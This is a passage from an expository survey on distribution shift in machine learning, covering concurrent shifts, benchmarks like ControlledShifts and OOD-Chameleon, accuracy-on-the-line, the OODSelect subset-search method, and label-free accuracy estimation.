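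The detectors may also have done poorly because the networks' features did not contain the difference between the two groups. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on those features, with the correct labels, to tell the groups apart. For refractive index and shear modulus it sometimes succeeded almost perfectly, so in those cases the features contained the difference and the detectors missed it. For the other three properties it did no better than chance, even where the compositions differed substantially. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network can predict bulk modulus, the resistance to compression, from density and average bond stiffness and discard other information. A material may therefore look representationally ID either because the training data contain similar materials or because the network has discarded the information that would set it apart.

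Discarding the difference is harmless if the property doesn't depend on it. ALIGNN's average error for bulk modulus was 0.060 on the ID groups and 0.061 on the OOD groups. Among the 153 combinations where the error rose, distance-based detectors worked better when the increase was larger. The size of the increase explained 45% of the variation in AUROC for the best of them. It explained about 23% for kernel density estimation, which fits the earlier finding that density and error are only loosely related.

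### Choosing the axis and the rule separately

"Leave out magnesium" combines two decisions: to describe materials by their elements, and to withhold every material with one of them. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, separate the two in a benchmark for predicting the movements of road users. A characterization function c turns each example s into a description c(s), and a splitting function f uses that description to assign the example to the training side or the test side:

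f(c(s)) = seen or unseen

The function c determines which property is used to define the shift, and f determines which materials to withhold based on that property. In the usual materials test, c lists the elements in a material and f withholds materials that contain magnesium. In SOAP-LOCO, c computes a material's SOAP vector and f withholds a cluster of materials with similar vectors.

Holding c fixed and varying f turns a yes-or-no shift into a graded one. *Transfer Learning from Homogeneous to Heterogeneous* (2026) did something close to this with molybdenum alloys, adapting a pretrained model to alloys that contain small amounts of a second metal. The average energy error was 77 meV per atom when the training data for this step excluded the second metal, and 20 when it included some data on that metal. Chromium was an outlier, with an error of 136 even after partial exposure. Excluding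 chromium, the averages are about 80 and 11. A little exposure made a large difference, as it did with the single extra slide in Camelyon17.

Navarro and colleagues built three benchmarks from the same set of about 45,000 driving scenes. One withholds the 15% of scenes with the most irrelevant road users, another the 15% with the most safety-critical situations, and the third the scenes with the most distinctive road layouts. The test sets overlap by only 1% to 9%. Across five models, the average error in the predicted final position was 21%, 11% and 13% higher on withheld scenes than on familiar ones, compared with less than 1% higher for a random split.

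They argue that re-splitting one dataset isolates the chosen shift, but other properties of a scene change with it. The withheld road layouts are mostly long, straight corridors, which are also easier to drive. The simplest model, which uses no map and ignores other road users, predicted final positions about 5% better on them than on the familiar roads, while the errors of the four larger models rose by 8% to 37%. The first benchmark also removes irrelevant road users from its test scenes, so these scenes differ from the training scenes in both the original amount of traffic and the editing. A crystal without oxygen likewise tends to differ from an oxide in other ways.

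## Concurrent shifts: changing several attributes at once

In most real data, as in the driving scenes, other attributes change along with the one that defines the split. Synthetic images avoid this problem because a program sets every attribute. Researchers can therefore change two or three attributes at once and compare the drop in performance with the drop from each change alone.

### Three ways to shift one attribute

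Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, describe three basic shifts, using a dataset called dSprites. Each dSprites image shows a square, an ellipse or a heart. The originals are greyscale, so researchers add the colours themselves. The classifier has to name the shape, and colour is the attribute that shifts. The test set contains every pairing of shape and colour equally often, but the training set does not:

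- Under a spurious correlation, each shape tends to have its own colour in training. *OoD-Bench* measures this kind of change as correlation shift.
- Under low data drift, some colours are rare in training.
- Under unseen data shift, some colours are absent from training.

The table shows invented training sets of 900 images. Each cell gives the number of squares, ellipses and hearts, in that order. The last column gives the total variation between the training and test sets.

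| Training set | Red | Yellow | Blue | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 0 |
| Spurious correlation | 300, 0, 0 | 0, 300, 0 | 0, 0, 300 | 0.67 |
| Low data drift | 10, 10, 10 | 145, 145, 145 | 145, 145, 145 | 0.30 |
| Unseen data shift | 0, 0, 0 | 150, 150, 150 | 150, 150, 150 | 0.33 |

If y is the shape and a is the colour, the probability of a pair is p(y, a) = p(y|a) p(a). A spurious correlation changes p(y|a), while the other two shifts change p(a). Any shift in p(y, a) is therefore some combination of the three.

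Wiles and colleagues note that shifts can happen in a continuum, and they treat unseen data shift as a special case of low data drift. When an attribute value goes from rare to absent in training, the name of the shift changes far more than its size, as with a test hospital's share of the training images in WILDS. They also require at least two colours to remain in training, since a model that has seen only one can't learn that colour doesn't matter.

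"A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift" compared 19 methods across more than 85,000 trained models. Pretraining and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) often helped a lot, but the best method varied with the dataset and the shift.

### Combining the three shifts

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applies these shifts to different attributes of the same images. It uses five datasets with labelled attributes: dSprites, Shapes3D (simple solids), small NORB (photographs of toys), CelebA (faces) and DeepFashion (clothes). In each dataset, one attribute is the label and three others can shift.

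Each dataset gives 33 cases. Nine have a single shift, since any of the three shifts can affect any of the three attributes. Another 18 combine two shifts, since each of the three possible pairs can be assigned to the attributes in six ways. The remaining six combine all three shifts. Five datasets therefore give 165 pairs of training and test data. Three WILDS datasets in which several shifts already occur together, iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17, bring the total to 168. Jeon and colleagues tested 26 algorithms and trained over 100,000 models.

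One combined case on dSprites ties shape to colour and leaves one background colour out of training. The training set has 1,091 images. In all but about 1% of them, squares are red, ellipses yellow and hearts blue. The background is orange or green, never purple, and size varies freely. The test set has 810 images, ten for each combination of shape, colour, background and size.

Averaged over the methods, the combination of a missing background and a spurious correlation was much harder than the missing background alone but hardly harder than the spurious correlation alone. Jeon and colleagues report almost no drop in accuracy when they add an unseen data shift to a spurious correlation.

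A classifier that has learned only colour is right about 99% of the time in training. In the test set, every colour appears equally often with every shape, so the classifier is right a third of the time, no better than chance. A purple background can't lower its accuracy further, because it ignores the background and is already at chance.

Accuracy generally fell as the number of simultaneous shifts rose, but the hardest shift tended to account for most of the drop. That shift was nearly always the spurious correlation, which was harder than the other two shifts combined.

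This ranking depends partly on how strong each shift was. On dSprites, a 99% correlation has about twice the total variation of one missing colour, so the ranking compares a nearly maximal shift with a milder one. A 60% correlation might well do less harm than a missing colour. On CelebA, where each attribute has only two values, both shifts have a total variation of about 0.5. But an unseen data shift then leaves only one value in training, which Wiles and colleagues' definition rules out.

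Training set size also matters. The Shapes3D training sets had 65 images for the spurious correlation and 624 for low data drift, so Jeon and colleagues compare the shifts mainly on dSprites and CelebA, where the training sets are nearly equal in size.

### Methods that help on several shifts

Jeon and colleagues also found that a method that improves accuracy under one shift tends to improve it under the others, even if its designers targeted only one. If this holds, a benchmark that varies a single attribute, such as colour, can identify good methods without testing every combination, although it will overestimate their accuracy when several attributes change.

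The table shows average accuracy for some of the methods, all using a ResNet18 network. "Controlled" refers to the five datasets with chosen shifts and "real" to the three from WILDS.

| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Real, from scratch | Real, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| RandAug (augmentation) | 71.5 | 85.3 | 51.9 | 68.3 |
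| AutoAug (augmentation) | 69.7 | 85.9 | 52.2 | 70.3 |
| PnD (removes spurious correlations) | 68.2 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 60.3 |
| L2D (learned augmentation) | 66.4 | 82.6 | 52.7 | 68.2 |
| Group DRO | 63.3 | 81.2 | 48.2 | 64.4 |
| IRM | 59.8 | 80.3 | 39.5 | 57.9 |

Pretraining on ImageNet helped far more than any choice of method. Augmentation was the best kind of method on the controlled datasets, with or without pretraining. On the real datasets, it raised accuracy only for pretrained networks and slightly lowered it for networks trained from scratch. PnD did much better than standard training on the controlled datasets when networks were trained from scratch, but worse in every other setting. A method that helps across controlled shifts can therefore fail to help with a new hospital or camera.

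### Independence conditions

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) argue in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that many domain generalization methods assume one particular relationship between the attribute and the label, and fail when the data contain a different one.

These methods train the model in the standard way but add a penalty that pushes its features to satisfy an independence condition. MMD, CORAL and DANN make the features alike across domains, while C-MMD and CDANN do so only within each class. IRM and VREx require the same features to predict the same label in every domain.

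The right condition depends on how the attribute is related to the label. Suppose the task is to tell high digits from low ones, which are equally common, and 90% of the high digits are red while 90% of the low ones are green. An ideal model would use only the digit's shape. But 90% of the red images show high digits, compared with 10% of the green ones, so shape and colour are not independent. A penalty that forces the features to be the same for red and green images would therefore discourage the model from using shape. Within each class, however, red and green digits have the same shapes, so the condition that applies within each class is correct.

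Rotation is simpler. If high and low digits are rotated by the same angles, shape is independent of the angle, both overall and within each class.

In other data, a hidden factor may influence both the attribute and the label. The ideal features are then independent of the attribute overall but not within a class, because when a label can arise in two ways, ruling out one makes the other more likely. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence condition is valid for every such relationship, so any method that always enforces the same condition will fail on some dataset.

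The paper's own method, CACM, requires the user to specify how each attribute is related to the label, then applies the condition that matches that relationship. The table compares CACM with five other methods on test domains absent from training. In the MNIST task, colour is linked to the label but rotation is not. In small NORB, lighting is linked to the kind of toy but azimuth (the viewing direction) is not.

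| Method | MNIST: colour | Rotation | Both | NORB: lighting | Azimuth | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 61.9 | 25.2 | 65.5 | 78.6 | 64.0 |
| CORAL | 28.5 | 62.5 | 23.5 | 64.7 | 77.2 | 62.9 |
| C-MMD | 29.4 | 62.3 | 32.2 | 65.8 | 76.9 | 61.0 |
| IRM | 50.0 | 61.2 | 39.6 | 66.7 | 75.7 | 61.7 |
| Mixup | 25.1 | 61.4 | 21.1 | 66.2 | 80.4 | 57.1 |
| CACM | 70.4 | 62.4 | 54.1 | 85.4 | 80.5 | 69.6 |

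All 15 existing methods, including ERM, scored below 50% on the MNIST task with both shifts, which is worse than guessing between the two classes. But they had already failed on colour alone, where the best of them, IRM, scored 50.0%, the same as guessing. On rotation, none differed from ERM by more than 1.3 points. MNIST therefore gives little evidence that methods which handle one shift fail when a second is added, because hardly any handled the first.

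The theorem doesn't fully explain the MNIST results either. C-MMD scored only 32.2%, even though it enforces the condition that applies within each class, which is valid for both colour and rotation. This is probably because C-MMD compares domains, and colour predicts the label in all the training domains. CACM compares red and green images directly, using colour labels that the other methods weren't given.

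A better test of the theory keeps the attribute labels and changes only the condition. For the lighting shift in small NORB, the correct condition compares the features within each class and domain.

| Features must be the same under every lighting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall | 72.7 |
| Within each domain | 76.2 |
| Within each class | 79.7 |
| Within each class and domain | 85.4 |

Accuracy was clearly highest with the correct condition. Even the worst of the others beat ERM's 65.5%, so using the lighting labels wrongly was better than not using them. However, Kaur and colleagues found that accuracy with a wrong condition could fall below 40% if the penalty was too strong.

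With both shifts present, CACM's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 65.1% when the two attributes were swapped, so that it treated lighting as azimuth and azimuth as lighting. The difference is only about two standard errors, but it is in the direction the theory predicts.

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) supports part of this explanation. According to the paper, methods such as DANN, which match inputs across domains, often align the background or colour instead of the features that determine the label.

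### How far the two studies conflict

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both find that combined shifts are usually harder than single ones. ERM's results on small NORB also fit the idea that the hardest shift dominates, since adding the azimuth shift to the lighting shift lowers its score by only 1.5 points.

CACM's results suggest that this dominance comes from the models and isn't a general property of shifts. On small NORB, CACM handles each shift fairly well on its own, with accuracies of 85.4% and 80.5%, but its accuracy falls to 69.6% when both are present. A second shift may do little harm only when the first has already lowered accuracy a lot. As methods get better at handling spurious correlations, tests that shift one attribute at a time could become less informative about combined shifts.

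The main disagreement is over whether methods that handle single shifts well also handle combined ones. On small NORB, Mixup, which trains on blends of images, did best of the existing methods when only azimuth changed and third best when only lighting changed, but worst when both changed. Someone relying on the single-attribute results could easily have chosen it. On a third dataset, which combines a spurious background with a change of weather, Mixup was the best of the existing methods, so it does not always fail on combined shifts.

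Much of the conflict comes from the choice of methods. The clearest successes in the study by Jeon and colleagues were augmentation methods, which don't enforce an independence condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. IRM, Group DRO and SagNet, which appear in both studies, gave little or no improvement over ERM on average when trained from scratch on the controlled datasets. All three did slightly worse than ERM on small NORB with both shifts.

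Both claims can be true, because Jeon and colleagues report a tendency averaged over many cases, while the theorem shows only that each fixed condition fails somewhere. Single-attribute tests are a reasonable way to find broadly useful methods such as augmentation, but a poor way to judge a method that depends on a particular link between attribute and label.

Jeon and colleagues also never apply the same kind of shift to two attributes at once, so their results don't cover two simultaneous spurious correlations. Li (2023), in *A Whac a Mole Dilemma*, built the UrbanCars dataset to test this case, using both the background and a nearby object as spurious cues. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) warns that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another. A method could then look better on a test of backgrounds while relying more on the nearby object.

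### Three numbers for a combined shift

Both studies mostly treat a shift as present or absent. Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, give each kind a magnitude. Their formulas cover tasks with two classes and one attribute with two values. Suppose the classes are squares and circles, and each shape is red or blue. With equal numbers of all four combinations in the test set, three shares describe the training set:

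d_sc = (red squares + blue circles) / all images

d_ls = (red squares + blue squares) / all images

d_cs = (red squares + red circles) / all images

The first measures the spurious correlation, the second measures the label shift, and the third measures the imbalance in the attribute, which they call covariate shift. Each runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning no shift. An attribute share of 0.9 is low data drift, and a share of 1 is unseen data shift because blue no longer occurs.

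For example, a training set of two red squares, three red circles, two blue squares and one blue circle has d_sc = 3/8, d_ls = 1/2 and d_cs = 5/8. It has a mild spurious correlation and a mild excess of red, but no label shift. To build a training set with chosen magnitudes, Jiang and Teney solve these equations for the four counts and draw that many images of each combination from a dataset with labelled attributes.

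The three magnitudes can't all be set freely, because no count can be negative. If 90% of the images are squares and 90% follow the pattern of red squares and blue circles, at least 80% must be red. Combining a strong spurious correlation with a strong label shift therefore also forces an imbalance in colour.

The three numbers also make it possible to detect a combination of shifts that a single distance can miss. In the example, the total variation between training and test data is 1/8, the same as it would be if only the spurious correlation or only the excess of red were present. Like the two scores in *OoD-Bench*, though, the magnitudes don't measure harm.

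Jiang and Teney use the magnitudes and other properties, such as dataset size, to predict which of five training methods will work best. They built 720 tasks from CelebA and trained a selector on 80% of them. They tested it on the remaining tasks and on MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. The table shows the worst-group error for classifiers built on a pretrained ResNet18.

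| Choice of training method | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| Always ERM | 57.8% | 47.1% |
| Always undersampling (dropping images from larger groups) | 49.8% | 40.1% |
| Chosen by OOD-Chameleon | 47.7% | 39.0% |
| Best method for each task, known in hindsight | 44.9% | 36.4% |

The best method depends on the mixture and strength of the shifts. A simplified version of the selector favoured ERM or oversampling for mild shifts, and undersampling for severe ones when there was enough data. But a single all-round method does nearly as well, since always undersampling scores only one or two points below the selector. This result fits the finding by Jeon and colleagues better than the theorem alone would suggest.

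### Too many combinations and too few labels

If each attribute can be unshifted or shifted in one of three ways, three attributes allow 63 shifts. Jeon and colleagues tested 33 of these per dataset. Ten attributes would allow over a million shifts, not counting differences in the strength of each shift.

The number of available images limits how many attributes a study can change at once. CelebA has labels for 40 yes-or-no attributes, which allow about a trillion combinations, but it has only about 200,000 images. Jeon and colleagues used just four of these attributes and had about 225 training images per case. They left out other attributes because too few images were available, and they suggest using image generators to fill the gaps.

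These methods can also combine only labelled attributes. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* points out that labels are costly and may not cover the shortcuts a particular model uses. Li found one such shortcut in ImageNet, where models associated a watermark with the class "carton". Adding a transparent watermark to the test images lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. A benchmark built from labels for background, lighting and colour would not have tested for this shortcut.

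To avoid needing labels, Jeon and colleagues grouped CelebA's images into six clusters using features from DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels. They trained on some clusters and tested on others. This can separate images by properties that nobody recorded, but the clusters have no names, so a drop in accuracy on one doesn't show which attributes changed.

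## OODSelect: what an average over shifted test data hides

When nobody has recorded the relevant attributes, researchers can divide a dataset by clustering images by a network's features, or by comparing which images each of many models classifies correctly. OODSelect, a method from 2025, uses the second approach. It finds that the data from a single hospital or camera can include a large group of images on which models with better ID scores do worse, whereas most earlier studies had found that such models also have better OOD scores.

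### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. For each shift, they plotted every model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. For most of the shifts, the points fell close to a straight line.

The line is straightest after a probit transform of both accuracies. The probit of an accuracy a is Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Accuracies of 50%, 84% and 97.7% have probits of 0, 1 and 2, so going from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as going from 50% to 84%. Without the transform, a trend would have to bend near the top, because no accuracy can exceed 100%.

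The line explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, and 98.4% among 162 models tested on later satellite images in FMoW. It fit less well on images from new wildlife cameras in iWildCam, explaining 88% of the variation among pretrained models and 54% among models trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line.

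*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) has a simple explanation for such lines. Suppose each classifier has a single level of skill s, and the difficulty of the images in a test set follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In a slightly simplified version, a classifier is right whenever its skill exceeds the image's difficulty. Its accuracy is then Φ((s − μ)/σ). If a second test set has mean μ′ and standard deviation σ′, then

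probit of OOD accuracy = (σ/σ′) × probit of ID accuracy + (μ − μ′)/σ′

This is the equation of a straight line. If the new images are half a standard deviation harder and equally varied, accuracy falls from 84% to 69% for one classifier and from 97.7% to 93% for a better one. The ranking of the classifiers never changes, because one number describes each classifier's skill on every kind of image.

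Many researchers took these lines as evidence that spurious correlations seldom matter in practice. A classifier that relies on a spurious correlation should gain ID accuracy and lose OOD accuracy. Enough such classifiers would produce a falling line, but studies almost never found one. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) therefore advised practitioners who want robust models to focus on reducing ID error.

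Miller and colleagues were more cautious and described several exceptions. On Camelyon17, the WILDS dataset of tissue slides, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. When the researchers added random noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, the line explained only 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise varied across pixels in the same way as the photographs.

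*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues instead that popular benchmarks produce the lines because their test data lack harmful changes in spurious correlations. If so, we learn more from the lines about the benchmarks than about how common such correlations are.

### Falling lines before OODSelect

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that earlier studies missed cases where OOD performance falls as ID performance rises because they compared a biased selection of models. They took ten networks that Koh and colleagues had trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes over the data. They also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty that pushed each to rely on different features from the others.

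In nearly all of the ten networks, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose, at least over part of the range. In some, it rose first and fell later. But the pattern disappeared when all the networks were plotted together using only the ordinary models trained for ten passes. The points formed a vertical band, with nearly equal ID accuracies and very different OOD accuracies. A study that trains every model to the end, or keeps only those with the best ID scores, would show only this band.

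Four of five further datasets also showed inverse correlations. In one of them, models sorted abstracts of scientific papers into 172 subjects and were tested on papers from a different period. Teney and colleagues say it's hard to estimate how common such cases are. Some of their trends are faint because the ID accuracies of ordinary models hardly varied.

They suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. A mild shift gives a rising line, a larger one gives no clear trend, and a still larger one gives a falling line. At the extreme, every model does badly and the line is flat. This ordering would be a convenient way to grade shifts, but they call it informal, and it assumes that a test set has only one pattern.

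Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified one cause of falling lines. They used a version of FMoW in which land use is correlated with world region, added label noise with a probability of 0.5, and trained more than 400 networks. Among networks that had memorized every training label, including the wrong ones, higher ID accuracy was associated with lower OOD accuracy. Without the label noise, the correlation was positive. It was also positive, though weaker, for networks that were trained on the wrong labels but did not memorize them all.

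Their explanation is that nothing relevant in an image can account for a wrong label, so a network has to memorize the label using irrelevant details. Memorizing may do little harm on familiar data, but it causes errors when those details change. More data doesn't necessarily help, because it brings more wrong labels to memorize. In a simulation with linear classifiers and noisy labels, larger training sets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. The FMoW experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because most real datasets surely have far fewer wrong labels.

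### A search over test examples

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the models fixed and varies which test examples are used. Its method, OODSelect, starts from a matrix Z with one row per model and one column per OOD test example. An entry is 1 if the model classifies the example correctly and 0 otherwise. OODSelect then searches for the S examples on which the models' OOD accuracy has the lowest correlation with their ID accuracy.

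Here is an invented case with three models, four photographs and S = 2, leaving out the probit transform:

| Model | ID accuracy | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Accuracy on all four | Accuracy on 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| B | 80% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 100% |
| C | 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% | 50% |

The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is 0.87 on all four photographs but −0.87 on photos 3 and 4. No other pair gives a negative correlation, so OODSelect should choose this one. The chosen subset is half of the test set, but the best model does worse than the others only on photo 4, which is a quarter of the test set. All three models get photo 3 right.

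Trying every subset is impossible with tens of thousands of examples. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore give each example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and use gradient descent to minimize

corr(ID accuracy, OOD accuracy weighted by s) + λ (S − Σ s_j)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and in practice most weights end up near 0 or 1. The search can get stuck in a local optimum, so it may miss a subset with a lower correlation.

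The OODSelect researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, with different architectures, pretraining and settings. They used 60% of the models to choose the test subset and 20% to tune the search. They report correlations only for the remaining 20%.

### The largest subsets

The chest X-ray task is to decide whether an image shows any abnormality. The training images come from four public collections and the test images from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR, which was collected at a single institution. Terra Incognita has photographs of ten kinds of animal from four camera locations, three for training and one, called L46, for testing. VLCS combines four collections of everyday photographs and uses one for testing.

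The table shows, for each dataset, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. Salaudeen and colleagues rounded the shares. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| Test data | Examples | Largest subset | Share | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 75% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
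| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 50% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 40% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 25% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The evidence is strongest for the chest X-rays and CivilComments. In a subset of 30,000 X-rays, about 42% of the test set, both kinds of correlation are −0.99. For CivilComments, the next size tested after 25,000 was 50,000, so the largest subset with a negative correlation could be well over half of the comments.

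The evidence for hospital 5 is weaker than the 40% suggests. (Judging by its size, this isn't the hospital WILDS uses for testing, which has 85,054 patches.) The 40% subset has a positive rank correlation, so a few extreme models probably produce the negative figure. By rank correlation, the largest subset at −0.3 or below has 15,000 patches, or about 10%. For PACS, where the test images are sketches, the equivalent subset has only 20 images. Salaudeen and colleagues say that rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged, which is true for the X-rays but not for these two datasets. They acknowledge that the PACS subset may be too small to be informative.

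A correlation of −0.46 means that ID accuracy explains about a fifth of the variation in accuracy on the subset, which doesn't imply that the best model on average comes last there. Some descriptions of the results go too far. In Jarvis's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT article, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The subset may also contain many X-rays like photo 3, which make it larger without favouring any model.

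The two versions of the abstract also differ in strength. In one, Salaudeen and colleagues write that accuracy on the line is "often" a result of combining different kinds of OOD example, but in the NeurIPS version they write only that it "can be". The cautious version seems right, since there are only seven test sets and two of them give weak results.

### Bobcats in infrared and patients with pleural disease

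In Terra Incognita, the bobcats that OODSelect leaves out tend to stand in the middle of the frame in daylight, like those in the training photographs. The ones it selects are often partly hidden or appear in infrared pictures. A model that has learned to rely on daylight could gain accuracy on the first group and lose it on the second. The examples fit this explanation, but Salaudeen and colleagues didn't test it, for instance by changing the lighting in a photograph.

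The X-rays come with medical and demographic records, which allow a more systematic comparison. A label for less common conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, applies to 68% of the selected X-rays, compared with 61% of the whole test set. Models that performed better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the central part of the chest. The subset also differs significantly from the whole test set in patients' sex, race and use of support devices.

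The seven-point difference looks small because a subset that makes up 77% of the data can't differ much from the whole. If both percentages refer to the subset of 55,000, the label applies to only about 38% of the X-rays left out. Even so, a random subset of that size would also contain most of the X-rays with the label, so the label alone describes the selection poorly.

Other datasets have no such records. Salaudeen and colleagues tried to describe their subsets automatically by having one model caption the images, another propose differences, and CLIP score the proposals. For Terra Incognita, this produced "frost" and "motion blur", which are believable for a wildlife camera. But the method also produced "extreme weather conditions" for the sketches in PACS and "x-ray or radiographic" for the everyday photographs in VLCS. They conclude that the descriptions aren't reliable.

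People may be unable to describe some subsets. Models can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray using features that people have so far been unable to see. OODSelect could find a subset that depends on such a feature, but nobody could identify the feature by looking at the images.

### Whether any search would find something

One objection is that, with so many possible subsets, some will have a negative correlation by chance. This could easily have happened in the invented example, where one photograph reverses the trend. Testing on held-out models is the best answer to this objection. If model C had missed photo 4 by accident, we would not expect other accurate models to miss it too.

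Held-out models could still resemble the ones used in the search, since a random split may put ResNets on both sides. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with each architecture family entirely on one side of the split. The correlations became weaker, but the conclusions held. Their example is the chest X-rays, where the original effect was strongest.

Three other ways of choosing subsets help to rule out simpler explanations:

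- **Random subsets** kept a strong positive correlation, except for some very small ones. Reducing the number of examples therefore doesn't reverse the trend.
- **The most misclassified examples** usually had a correlation near zero. This is partly automatic, because if every model fails on every example, their accuracies don't differ. For 7,500 X-rays, however, the correlation was −0.44, so the hardest examples do sometimes favour weaker models.
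- **The examples furthest from the training data** in CLIP's representation space often had positive correlations, in some cases higher than for random subsets. Distance of the kind that IS-OOD uses to grade images would therefore have missed these failures.

The subsets are also fairly stable across sizes. Salaudeen and colleagues searched separately for each size, and subsets of neighbouring sizes overlapped more than random ones would.

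Together, these checks make chance an unlikely explanation for the larger subsets, but they don't establish that spurious correlations are responsible. Wrong labels in the test data could have a similar effect, because the better a model is, the more often it will disagree with a wrong label. This would happen with held-out models too. The check on the most misclassified examples doesn't rule it out either, since weak models may match many of the wrong labels.

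Another experiment provides some evidence that wrong labels don't explain the failures. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models that had not been trained on these tasks, and found that ID accuracy correlated strongly and positively with accuracy on the selected subsets, from 0.62 to 1.00. If the labels were wrong, the vision-language models with higher ID accuracy should also have done worse on those subsets. The failures therefore seem to depend on what the other models learned from the ID training data. As Salaudeen and colleagues note, this doesn't show that vision-language models are immune to spurious correlations, because the ID images and the selected images may be equally familiar to them, or equally unfamiliar.

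All these tests use new models on the same images, so a test on new images would also be useful. If infrared light explains the Terra Incognita result, models with lower ID accuracy should also do better on new infrared photographs from the same camera.

### More than one shift in one hospital

A benchmark that treats a new hospital as one shift usually reports one OOD accuracy for each model. The X-ray results suggest that this average can combine two groups of patients for whom the models' rankings differ. A hospital that wants the best average should still choose by ID accuracy, since the overall correlation is 0.85. But a clinic whose patients mostly resemble the selected group might do better with a model that has lower ID accuracy.

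This is a different problem from the ones WILDS already measures. The worst-group score in CivilComments can reveal a failure only for groups someone has defined in advance. A breakdown by camera wouldn't help in Terra Incognita either, because all the test photographs come from one camera.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), a study of language models, gives one way to check whether two test sets measure the same thing. It removes the effect of ID performance from the scores on each OOD test set and then correlates the remaining differences. Researchers could apply the same calculation to two parts of one hospital's data, such as patients with and without pleural disease. A negative correlation would be a good reason to report the two parts separately.

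### Predicting accuracy without labels

Accuracy on the line is also useful for estimating a model's accuracy in a new place without labels from that place. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to do this with several models. When accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree tends to follow a line with the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the agreement line can be used to estimate OOD accuracy from ID accuracy.

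*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this method and nine others on 29 OOD datasets with 1,444 models. It scored each method by the rank correlation between the method's predictions and the models' true accuracies. The table shows three methods and how many of the ten scored above 0.7. ATC uses the share of predictions above a confidence threshold, and COTT compares the predicted labels with the labels in the ID data.

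| Test data | Agreement | ATC | COTT | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (corruptions) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 9 |
| FMoW (years and regions) | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 4 |
| Terra Incognita (cameras) | 0.42 | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 (hospitals) | −0.64 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Waterbirds (waterbirds on land) | 0.47 | 0.22 | −0.88 | 1 |
| CelebA (blond men) | 0.16 | 0.39 | −0.83 | 0 |
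| CheXpert (ill women) | −0.53 | 0.05 | −0.85 | 1 |

The last three datasets have subpopulation shifts, and their test data are the group on which models usually do worst. Almost every method failed on these datasets. Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the cause. Most blond people in CelebA's training data are women, so a model may be confident that a blond man isn't blond, and a method that relies on confidence will overestimate the model's accuracy.

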